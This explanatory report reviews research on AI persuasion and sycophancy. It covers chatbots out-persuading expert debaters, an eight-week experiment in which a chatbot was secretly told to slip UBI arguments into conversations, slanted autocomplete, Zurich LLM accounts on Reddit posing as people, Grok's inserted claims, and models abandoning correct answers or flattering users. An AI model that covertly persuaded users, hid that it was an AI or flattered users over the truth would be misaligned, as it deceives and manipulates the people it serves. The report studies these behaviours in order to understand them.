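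The human persuaders had several advantages. One group was the best performers from a three-week tournament in which 1,154 people had competed to change strangers' minds. Another was 56 debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policies, were paid to research them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. A third group came from a UK fundraising firm, where the typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations with the public.

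| Human persuaders | Number | Opinion shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tournament performers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Of the people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. In the first two experiments, none of the human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

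For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI, saw which of their old conversations had worked, and looked at what the AI would have written at any point. They then wrote longer messages with more claims, but their improvement of 1.0 point could have been due to chance. AI still led them by 4.1 points. Before the coaching, it had led them by 6.0 points when they were compared only with the AI in their own experiment.

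The AI's lead over the coached debaters vanished when the researchers held it to roughly human speed and length. Before that, the AI had replied with 294 words in under a second, while a debater's message averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to arrive. The estimated difference under the limits was 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from 1.7 points in the debaters' favour to 1.6 in the AI's.

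Because the researchers limited speed and length together, we can't be sure which mattered. The number of messages hardly changed, so length probably mattered more than speed. The limits reduced the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. They also lowered participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points out of 100. Ratings of how well it had understood them fell about half as much.

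The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. The coached debaters made only about five claims per conversation, judging by the increase that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues report, yet they did as well as the slowed-down AI, which made 12. People may choose better claims than the AI or explain them better. Each extra claim also seems to add less as the number grows. When the AI made 37 claims instead of 12, its effect rose by 4.2 points, or 0.17 per extra claim. The figure was 0.30 per claim in the 2025 experiments, where conversations usually contained far fewer claims.

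Most of the effect faded. In September 2026 the team surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

The contest took place in text, between strangers, on a website where nobody could paste in a prepared answer. These conditions suit a chatbot, which writes instantly. An experienced politician in a town hall, or a friend whose judgment the listener trusts, might be more persuasive than the debaters were.

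### Why earlier studies found a draw

A few years earlier, the evidence suggested that AI and people were about equally persuasive. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants. The meta-analysis found no difference between the effects of AI and human communicators on perceptions, attitudes or behaviour, but AI was worse at changing people's intentions.

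That analysis appeared in 2023, so it mostly reflects systems much weaker than today's. It also combined very different uses of AI, including newscasts and live chats. A newsreader with a fixed script can't answer a viewer's doubts or produce 37 claims on request, so there was little reason to expect an AI newsreader to persuade better than a human one.

Some early studies of LLMs were also too small to detect modest effects. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no significant benefit when GPT-4 tailored messages to individuals. This result is expected if the true benefit is around 0.4 points, which only a very large experiment can detect.

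*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a single generic one. Much larger experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did find a difference. A 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved people by 6.9 points, and a conversation moved them by 3.6 points more. The message therefore had about two thirds of the conversation's effect, close to the four fifths found for a single message against conspiracy theories.

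The slowed-down AI only matched the coached debaters, although AI without those limits beat them. An experiment that restricts an AI to short messages may therefore find it only as persuasive as people, even if the model is excellent. The recent results come from stronger models that could write at length and, in many cases, were told to use facts.

### Donations and petitions

People can agree with a cause without acting on it. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. Some talked to Claude Opus 4.6 and others to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the same charity from 2016 to 2023. The researchers told Claude to explain concretely what a donation would achieve.

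Compared with a control group that chatted about something unrelated, Claude increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence. Claude's effect was more than three times as large, but the exact ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is more reliable, with a confidence interval from 11.3 to 18.1. Claude persuaded more people to give, and its donors gave more.

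Participants had little at stake, since they were giving away part of a bonus they had just received and could lose at most £1. In its earlier work for the charity, AppcoUK raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each. People who will give a few pence in a survey may still refuse to hand over bank details. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the earlier conversations with Claude nor those with the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave.

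*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by several of the same researchers, reports that conversations with AI also led people to sign real petitions and donate money. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues summarise the study as finding that a chatbot's effect on attitudes can be unrelated to its effect on behaviour. Conversations dense with information work best for changing opinions, but they were less effective at getting people to act. Information about what an action would achieve worked better, so the team chose it for the fundraising experiment.

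This is a reason to be careful about predicting behaviour from opinion scores. A chatbot may shift someone's opinion on immigration by 10 points without getting them to vote. It might also get someone to sign a petition by explaining what the petition could achieve, even if their opinion barely changes.

### Do people persuaded by facts understand more?

These results can be read as hopeful, because people changed their minds when they heard relevant information and resisted a chatbot that offered only analogies and sentiment. In the published peer reviews of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), one referee asked whether polite and fairly accurate chatbots might be mildly reassuring, given the quality of cable news, social media posts and the political theories of friends and family. If people use chatbots in place of worse sources, their beliefs could become more accurate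 even though chatbots make mistakes.

But chatbots can persuade people without leaving them well informed. In Canada, chatbots whose claims scored about 80 out of 100 for accuracy pushed similar voters 10 points apart, depending only on which candidate the researchers had told the chatbots to support. Rand says in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

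In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, Argyle argues that persuasion serves democracy only when people can consider reliable information about many positions. A conversation with one persuasive chatbot doesn't meet this condition, even if everything the chatbot says is true, but two accurate chatbots arguing opposite sides to the same voter might meet it.

People are also bad at noticing when a chatbot is inaccurate. In the contest with experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to how strongly participants felt their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were linked as strongly as true ones to the feeling of having learned a lot. This threatens calibration, since someone who has just absorbed several errors may feel better informed and more confident. The pace also makes checking hard, since 37 claims in 14 minutes is about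 one every 23 seconds.

A person who hears the other side's case may at least learn why its supporters believe it. In Poland, people who talked to a chatbot supporting Karol Nawrocki felt 4.5 points warmer towards his voters than people who talked to one supporting Rafał Trzaskowski. But they could have felt warmer without learning why those voters supported him.

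## Persuasion in everyday use

In most persuasion experiments so far, researchers paid people to discuss a particular topic with a chatbot. This guarantees that people receive the message, so these experiments measure only whether people accept it. Outside an experiment, the message also has to reach them. A field experiment from November 2026 tested both reach and acceptance. For eight weeks, a chatbot slipped arguments about one policy into ordinary conversations. This changed people's views roughly a tenth as much as a single conversation devoted to the policy.

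### An eight-week field experiment

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot service with web search, voice input and most of ChatGPT's other familiar features. They recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

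For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a version of the chatbot with a secret instruction about universal basic income (UBI), a policy of regular, unconditional payments to everyone. This version argued against UBI with supporters and for it with opponents. Another 1,106 people used the same chatbot without the instruction. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, but in the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of UBI. Everyone earned $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations.

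The team chose UBI to give covert persuasion a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm views on it, and it relates to everyday subjects such as jobs, money and automation. The team secretly instructed the chatbot to wait for a natural opening and then make its case in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation. Someone who asked how to rebuild their savings after losing a job might get ordinary advice, plus a remark that a guaranteed monthly payment would make gaps in income easier to survive.

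| Outcome | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in views on UBI | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 SD | 0.31 to 0.41 SD |
| Shift in support for paying every adult $1,500 a month | 1 point | 21 points |
| Rise in the feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade | 0.13 SD | 1.55 SD |

The covert effect was only just distinguishable from zero. Surveys during the eight weeks, which had a single question about UBI, detected no effect in any week and no sign of a gradual build-up.

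### Why covert persuasion did so little

Velez and colleagues had expected the chatbot to mention UBI to nearly everyone in the covert group, but after five weeks it had done so with only a third of them. The team then added an economics story to the daily news digest and put suggested topics about money and the economy on the home page for all three groups. The share of the covert group to whom the chatbot had mentioned UBI rose to 60% by the end, but UBI still came up in only about 3.4% of that group's conversations.

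Some of those mentions didn't clearly argue the assigned side. Counting only the ones that did, assignment to the covert chatbot raised the share of people who received the argument at least once by 51 percentage points. If the secret instruction affected nobody else, its average effect on the people it reached was

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD.

The open conversation's effect of 0.36 SD was about five times the 0.07 SD effect on people who received the argument. Low exposure therefore accounts for a factor of about two in the tenfold gap, and the weaker effect on those reached accounts for a factor of about five. The factor of five is imprecise because the confidence interval for the 0.07 SD effect runs from 0 to 0.14. The open conversation could have been less than three times as effective per person reached, or many times more effective.

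A passing remark is a weak form of persuasion, especially if chatbots persuade mainly by supplying many facts. The sentences that named UBI totaled 54 words in a typical covert conversation and 212 in the open one. Hearing such remarks more often didn't seem to change views more. The third of participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most opportunities for these remarks had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their views moved no further.

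Timing may also matter. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while someone in the covert group might have last read about UBI weeks before the survey. Among people who had a conversation suited to UBI within a day of the survey, the estimated effect per person reached was 0.14 SD, twice the overall figure. This comparison isn't randomised, because it depends on what people chose to talk about, but it suggests that part of the gap arose because the effect faded over time.

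An earlier test on the same service shows that a secret instruction can work when people discuss the subject it concerns. The team paid participants to talk with the chatbot about social media, and randomly instructed it either to present social media as good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 SD more than the balanced one. The difference was 0.10 SD after three weeks and too small to distinguish from zero after nine.

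### What users noticed, and what the experiment leaves open

Covert persuasion made some people suspicious even when it came only one or two sentences at a time. Compared with users of the ordinary chatbot, the covert group rated the service as more biased (by 0.12 SD) and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it (by 0.11 SD each). Their trust in it didn't fall, though, and they sent about as many messages. The researchers were paying them to keep talking, so their behaviour is weak evidence of whether paying customers would leave.

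These reactions make it hard for a company to steer its users in secret. It could raise politics more often or argue harder, but either would make the effort easier to notice.

Persuasion was probably easier in this experiment than it would be elsewhere because the issue was obscure, the payments kept people talking, and the added news story and topics created opportunities to persuade them. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on polarised issues or in a prominent election. The volunteers were also more Democratic and more politically engaged than voters in general.

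Other features of the study probably made persuasion harder. The team deliberately kept the instruction mild and didn't train the models to persuade, though a company could. It also didn't slant the sources the chatbot drew on, which political campaigns now try to do from outside the chatbot companies. Participants had used the service for only a month before the covert persuasion began, and a person who has confided in the same chatbot for years may be less guarded. The consent form had also told participants they might see persuasive information.

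The experiment was too imprecise to show whether covert persuasion on this scale would change any votes. The estimated effect was one percentage point, which could decide a close election, but the confidence interval runs from 1.6 points in the wrong direction to 3.7 points in the intended one.

### How often people bring up politics

A chatbot has the best chance to persuade users when they raise politics themselves. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 US conversations with Claude from one week in September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. Users asked for advice on whom or what to vote for in only 0.01% of conversations, or about 25.

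Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* used a narrower definition of politics and found that about half a percent of conversations in April and May were political, roughly the same share as home furnishing. Only 3% of these ended in advice or a recommendation. Holding a primary election in May raised a state's share of political conversations by about 20%. The article also warns against dismissing small shares. Facebook executives used to point out that politics made up only about 6% of what users saw in their feeds, but that did little to settle whether Facebook affected elections.

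According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10% of US conversations with Claude on Election Day touched on politics, and more than 5% were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the September figure. Averages from ordinary weeks therefore understate how often people consult a chatbot when its answer could still affect their vote.

Most of these users wanted information, such as where a candidate stood on an issue. But Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask for help weighing their options or deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures. Voters know least about those contests, and Lin and colleagues found chatbots far more persuasive on an unfamiliar ballot measure than on the choice between Trump and Harris. A slanted chatbot is therefore more likely to change the result of a county judge's election than a presidential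 one.

It is unclear how many voters use chatbots this way. Free Systems notes that pollsters rarely ask about political use, and Claude's users may differ from ChatGPT's. Reporters have found some people who rely on chatbots heavily. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. It said it shouldn't tell him how to vote, but offered to compare the candidates on criteria he chose. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot might select facts that reinforce what a voter already leans towards: "So you leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world."

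### Suggestions inside a person's own writing

AI can also influence people who never ask it a question. Many email programs and word processors suggest how to finish a sentence, and *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes these suggestions as the most common way AI text enters people's writing. If the suggestions favour one side of an issue, the writer may express that side's view and perhaps adopt it.

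Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. The others saw GPT-3 suggest a continuation in grey text whenever they stopped typing for three quarters of a second, and they could accept it word by word. The researchers had secretly instructed GPT-3 to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. In early tests, the model tended to follow writers who strongly disagreed with its assigned opinion, so the researchers inserted a reminder of that opinion just before the writer's latest sentence.

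The model's suggestions affected both the opinions in the posts and those the writers gave in a survey afterwards. Jakesch and colleagues call this "latent persuasion". Unlike a campaign message, it can be unintended, because a model can favour an opinion without being designed to.

A larger follow-up, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people in total and again found that writers' attitudes moved towards the assistant's position. The issues were more contentious this time, and included the death penalty, standardised tests in education and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

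Suppose Ruth writes to her residents' association about the cracked wall. She types "I think the tree", and the software suggests "is a danger to the whole street". Accepting it saves her a few seconds, and once she has sent the sentence under her own name, she may feel some need to stand by it. She would have no reason to think anyone had tried to persuade her.

These experiments have the same problem of reach, though. The researchers chose the topic, asked everyone to write about it and used deliberately one-sided assistants. Most everyday writing gives a slanted assistant few chances to influence the writer, just as the covert chatbot had few chances to promote UBI. The effect would matter most for people who often write about politics, whose readers would also see the slanted text.

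### Hidden identities and steered chatbots

An AI system can also hide that it is an AI. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran LLM accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reports that the accounts changed minds at a rate in the 98th percentile of real users. One account posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor, and a third as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers scrapped the study after a backlash.

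For comparison, when OpenAI had contractors rate arguments that GPT-4o wrote in the style of the forum, their ratings placed the model at about the 78th percentile. Linch suggests that laboratory tests may miss some of what models can do. But the two figures measure different things, because the contractors judged how good an argument seemed, while the forum's users reported whether it had changed their mind. Everyone who posts on r/ChangeMyView has also asked for counterarguments, so the accounts had a willing audience. The experiment is better evidence that AI accounts can pass as people and lie effectively than that they can persuade people who haven't asked for counterarguments.

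A chatbot's owner doesn't need fake accounts to reach people, because the chatbot already has users. In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects, such as baseball and sinus treatments. The claims reached people, but the insertions were so blatant that they became national news.

Subtler steering would be harder to spot. *Playing with the dials of belief* points out that outsiders can see little of how the major AI companies choose a chatbot's settings or how often they change them. It considers a well-meant change that makes chatbots more soothing in political conversations. If training had already taught the model to treat one community's anger about policing as abusive, the change might mute that anger but leave complaints about taxes untouched. Nobody would have told the chatbot to take a side, and each answer might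 seem reasonable by itself.

Velez and colleagues are more optimistic about detection because covert persuasion has to appear somewhere in what a chatbot writes. Independent auditors could regularly ask it the same questions and look for politicised changes in its answers. This should catch a general slant, but it would be harder to catch an instruction like the one in Velez and colleagues' own experiment, which told the chatbot to oppose each user's existing view and surfaced in only a few conversations in a hundred. Auditors would need many accounts with different stated opinions, and many conversations.

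### Warnings and accusations of bias

Telling people that a chatbot may be trying to persuade them can make it less persuasive. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a few-sentence warning that LLMs can sound confident while being wrong, can be instructed to manipulate, and may present only one side. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total, GPT-4.1 argued about housing policy and Grok 4.5 about various political questions.

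People who had read the warning changed their views 48% less than those who hadn't (confidence interval 37% to 60%). Revealing which side the chatbot would take made no clear further difference. The warning didn't significantly reduce people's general trust in AI, so they seem to have become wary of political arguments in particular.

A warning could reduce a chatbot's persuasiveness just as much when the chatbot's claims are true. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had GPT-4.1 talk to 2,144 Americans about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning added a photograph of Sam Altman with a politician from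 that party.

That version of the message about bias reduced the correction by 28%. Among people who had firmly held the mistaken belief, 22% abandoned it, compared with 34% of those who saw no message about bias. People who saw the message wrote more and argued more instead of withdrawing from the conversation. The message also lowered their trust in AI. Politicians who accuse chatbots of bias may therefore protect their supporters from some manipulation, but they make it harder to correct their supporters' mistakes.

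Warning people that an AI may influence them doesn't always reduce its effect. When Costello, Pennycook and Rand told believers in conspiracy theories that the AI would try to change their minds, the effect of the conversation was not clearly smaller. With slanted writing assistants, neither warning people beforehand nor telling them about the bias afterwards reduced the shift in their attitudes. This may be because people who have accepted a suggestion would have to argue against their own sentence, which is harder than arguing back in a conversation.

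### What the gap means for stronger models

In 2023 Sam Altman predicted that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before general intelligence. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that this has happened in experiments but not in the real world. In the 2026 midterms, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90% of that spending, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

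The election result is weak evidence, since an advertisement made with AI isn't a conversation and Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements. A better indication comes from campaigns that sent voters text messages written by chatbots. One reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied. Suppose it had texted 100,000 people, and that everyone who replied was as easy to persuade as the people who had the open conversation about UBI, with its 21-point shift. The campaign would have gained

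100,000 × 0.017 × 0.21 ≈ 357 votes,

or about 0.4% of the people it contacted. The true number would probably be lower, because some people who reply soon stop and because voters hold firmer views on candidates than on UBI.

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) also considers attention the main bottleneck. He cites an estimate that persuading one voter with an LLM costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The conversation costs almost nothing, so most of the money goes on getting someone to have it. Television and doorstep campaigning have the same difficulty. In the 1950s, researchers were already trying to explain why experiments found larger effects than surveys of the public did.

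The disagreement is over whether better models would remove the bottleneck, which Simon expects to last for the foreseeable future. For Tadepalli, the gap may be a reason to doubt that progress on easily graded tasks will extend to those that are harder to grade. Most abilities that are hard to grade, such as judgment in research, offer little real-world evidence to check test scores against. Persuasion is an exception, and the high scores there have not carried over to real-world use.

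Linch agrees that current systems are less impressive in everyday use than in the laboratory, and places them somewhere between an ordinary person and a typical professional persuader. But Linch counts capturing attention and building relationships as part of persuasion. By that definition, reaching people is partly a skill that a stronger model could improve at. Linch also thinks ethical limits keep researchers from measuring what a model can do when it is allowed to lie.

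In the text-message example, a model that argued twice as well would gain the campaign another 357 votes, while one that got a third of voters to reply but persuaded them no better than today's models would gain it about 7,000. No experiment described here tested whether stronger models are better at getting strangers to reply.

A company that runs a popular chatbot may be able to reach more people without a stronger model. In the UBI experiment, a news story and a few suggested topics nearly doubled the share of people who encountered the policy within three weeks, while the models and the secret instruction stayed the same.

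## Why chatbots agree with their users, and what that does

The chatbots in the persuasion experiments argued for whichever side the researchers had chosen. Without such an instruction, a chatbot often leans towards the side its user has already taken. This sycophancy arises partly because developers train models on people's ratings. A sycophantic chatbot may drop a correct answer because the user objects, or approve of something the user did that most people would criticise. Studies disagree widely about how often chatbots drop correct answers, but there is better evidence that their approval makes people surer they were right in a quarrel and less willing to resolve it.

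### How ratings teach a model to agree

During post-training, developers often show raters two answers to the same question and record which one they prefer. They use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score, r. In the standard version, the probability that a rater prefers answer a to answer b depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

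Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as the gap grows.

Developers then train the chatbot to write answers with high scores while staying fairly close to how it wrote before. If this worked perfectly, the chance of each answer after training would be proportional to

(its chance before training) × exp(r / β).

The number β sets how firmly the training holds the chatbot to its original behaviour. When β is small, the scores matter more.

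Suppose Ruth tells a chatbot about the damp patch next to her drain but adds that she is sure Omar's tree cracked her wall. The chatbot can agree with her or tell her that the drain is a likelier cause. If raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time, the gap between the two scores is

ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.405.

If the chatbot was equally likely to give either answer before training, then with β = 0.1 the odds that it agrees become

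exp(0.405 / 0.1) ≈ 57 to 1.

It would now agree with Ruth about 98% of the time. With β = 1, the odds would be 1.5 to 1, so it would agree 60% of the time, as often as the raters preferred agreement. Strong training can therefore turn a mild preference among raters into near-certain agreement.

The effect also depends on how often the chatbot agreed before this training. If it had agreed with Ruth only 0.1% of the time, the same training would raise that to about 5%. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that, in general, the more certain the original model is of its answer, the less a biased reward can change it. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the technical name for this kind of training.)

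The example is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. The formula assumes unlimited ratings and perfect optimisation, while real reward models learn from a limited number of comparisons and make mistakes. Raters also reward accuracy. Scores vary a lot among answers that agree with the user, so a few with very high scores can make a model more sycophantic even if agreeing answers score worse on average.

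Shapira and colleagues also looked for this bias in publicly available reward models. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then had the reward models score them. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average.

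Picking the highest-scoring answer from more drafts increased agreement with the user's mistake on those questions and reduced it on the others. Training on ratings can therefore make a model either more or less honest, depending on which answers the raters favour.

Raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's misconception. An influential early study by Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for how truthful it was. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that the bias is worse when users rate answers to their own questions, as they do when they click a thumbs-up button.

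The best-known public case came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made ChatGPT too flattering. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. This fits the theory, but we can't tell from one company's account of one update how much of the problem came from the ratings and how much from the way OpenAI trained the model on them.

### Dropping a correct answer

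Two studies from 2026 measured how chatbots respond when a user insists on something false. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first, by Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona. They wrote 100 false statements, from "Cheese is green" to "All spiders are venomous to humans", and repeated each one 50 times in a single conversation with each of seven models.

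GPT-3.5, the oldest of the seven models, accepted the false statement in 12.3% of its replies. Gemini 1.5 Pro did so in 3.1%, and the other five in less than 1.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate, with four such replies out of 5,000. These figures may slightly overstate how often the models accepted the statement, because the researchers also counted replies that rejected it but added another serious error.

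GPT-3.5 accepted 3 of the 100 statements the first time the user made them and 18 the fiftieth time, so a test that asked only once would have missed most of this weakness. In some conversations it switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting the same claim. The text that the model is continuing includes the user's repetitions and any earlier concession.

The Arizona team also argued with the models, using 33 messages that went from mild disagreement to insults. According to ScholarPeer's *Repeated Falsehoods Can Make AI Models Change Their Minds* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 accepted the falsehood in 22.2% of its replies, the most of any model. But many of its replies were sarcastic, and the people classifying replies disagreed more about DeepSeek-R1's than about any other model's, so the true figure could be quite different.

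The second study, by UNESCO and University College London (UCL), found that models gave in to users much more. *AI gets climate science right* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that researchers challenged correct answers 15 leading models had given to climate questions, first with simple disagreement, then with claims of expertise and invented evidence. Every model abandoned some of its correct answers, and some models endorsed the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points, according to *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (Das, 2026).

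| | University of Arizona | UNESCO and UCL |
|---|---|---|
| Models put under pressure | 7 older models | 15 leading models |
| Subject | General knowledge | Climate |
| Kind of pressure | The same false statement 50 times | Disagreement, claimed expertise, invented evidence |
| What the result measures | Share of all replies that accepted the falsehood | Fall in accuracy under pressure |
| Result | 0.08% to 12.3% | 31 to 35 points |

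In the climate study, about 80% of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement. If about 33 of every 100 answers changed, roughly 26 changed at that point and 7 changed later.

The studies' results differ partly because they counted different things. The Arizona figure is an average over all 50 replies, including the early ones, in which most models did not change their position. If the team had counted only the final reply, GPT-3.5's figure would have been 18%.

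The questions probably matter more. The theory predicts that a model gives way more easily when its confidence is low, and few models have low confidence about whether cheese is green. In the Arizona study, obscure statements made up 18% of the total but a larger share of the ones the models accepted. In other parts of the climate study, even the strongest models were right only 71% to 77% of the time when judging whether a piece of evidence supported a scientific claim.

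The kinds of pressure also differed in how much reason they gave the model to change its answer. A model can't check whether a user really is a climate scientist, so it could reasonably become somewhat less confident when someone claims to be one and presents data. Simple disagreement gives it much less reason to change its answer, yet it caused most of the reversals.

An audit of five chatbots adds to the evidence that some models give in to users more often than others. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* describes how researchers asked more than 40,000 questions about popular films and novels, then nudged the chatbots towards falsehoods. Gemini and DeepSeek gave in nearly half the time, ChatGPT and Grok less often, and Claude least. The rate depends heavily on the model, the subject and what the user says, so no single figure applies to all chatbots.

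Caving to objections also makes it hard for users to learn by challenging a chatbot. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time, drops a third of its correct answers when a user objects, and corrects 80% of its wrong ones. If a user objects to 100 answers chosen at random, the chatbot would change about 30 correct answers and 8 wrong ones. About four in five changes would make the answer worse, though each would look like a correction. Users who know enough to object mainly to wrong answers would do better, but they need the chatbot's help less.

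### Approving of what the user did

A chatbot can also be sycophantic about matters that have no clear factual answer. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, call this "social sycophancy". If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies "You did what's right for you", the chatbot contradicts the user but still flatters them.

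The team measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, affirmed what a user had done or planned to do. The models did this 49% more often than people did, a widely quoted figure based on three sets of messages.

The first set was 3,027 general requests for advice. People affirmed the writer's actions in 39% of their replies, and the models' rate was 48 percentage points higher on average. The second set was 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The team chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, so the human approval rate was 0% by design. The models approved of the writer's actions in 51% of the posts. The third set was 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed 47% of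 them.

The headline figure of 49% matches the average of 48, 51 and 47, which suggests it is a gap in percentage points. The phrase "49% more often" understates the gap. If people approve of 39 actions in 100, 49% more would be 58, but the models approved of about 87.

### What approval does to a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how this approval affects people. In the first two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in a conflict adapted from the Reddit forum. They read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour, then wrote a message to the other person. In the third, they recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The flattering version of the chatbot approved of users about as often as leading commercial chatbots did.

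Participants then rated on seven-point scales how right they thought they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. The table shows the average difference in ratings between those who received approval and those who received criticism.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
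| Imagined conflict, tone varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, supposed source varied | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed a real conflict, about which they probably already had firm views. People's messages to the other person changed as well as their ratings. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of those who received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received approval.

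These results matter for whether people understand each other, because the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which someone in a quarrel needs to hear. A chatbot also gets only one side of the story. If Ruth describes Omar as a stubborn man who cares more about a tree than about her children's safety, the chatbot has no information about his late wife. It could ask why the tree might matter to him. If it instead tells Ruth that she is right to put her family first, she has less reason to ask him herself. Omar might get the same reassurance from his own chatbot, leaving them both more certain that they are right and further from agreeing.

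Participants nevertheless preferred the flattering version. They rated its replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were about 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Many described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the second experiment, approval had a stronger effect on people who thought its source was objective.

Changing the reply's tone or labeling its source did little to reduce its influence. A machine-like reply influenced people about as much as a warm, human-sounding one. Participants who believed an AI had written the reply trusted it less than those who thought a person had, but it changed their judgment just as much.

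Users' preference for flattery gives companies a commercial reason to keep it, since a chatbot that tells people to apologise may lose customers to one that doesn't. The preference also influences training if developers use satisfaction ratings to decide which answers to encourage.

### How much the experiments can show

The main weakness in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues is the comparison group. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, the researchers instructed the comparison chatbot to be critical of the user, but polite. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore have arisen because criticism made people humbler, and we can't tell how much. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group and explain that participants often took neutral replies as approval. That would be a problem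 for any chatbot that tries to stay out of a dispute.

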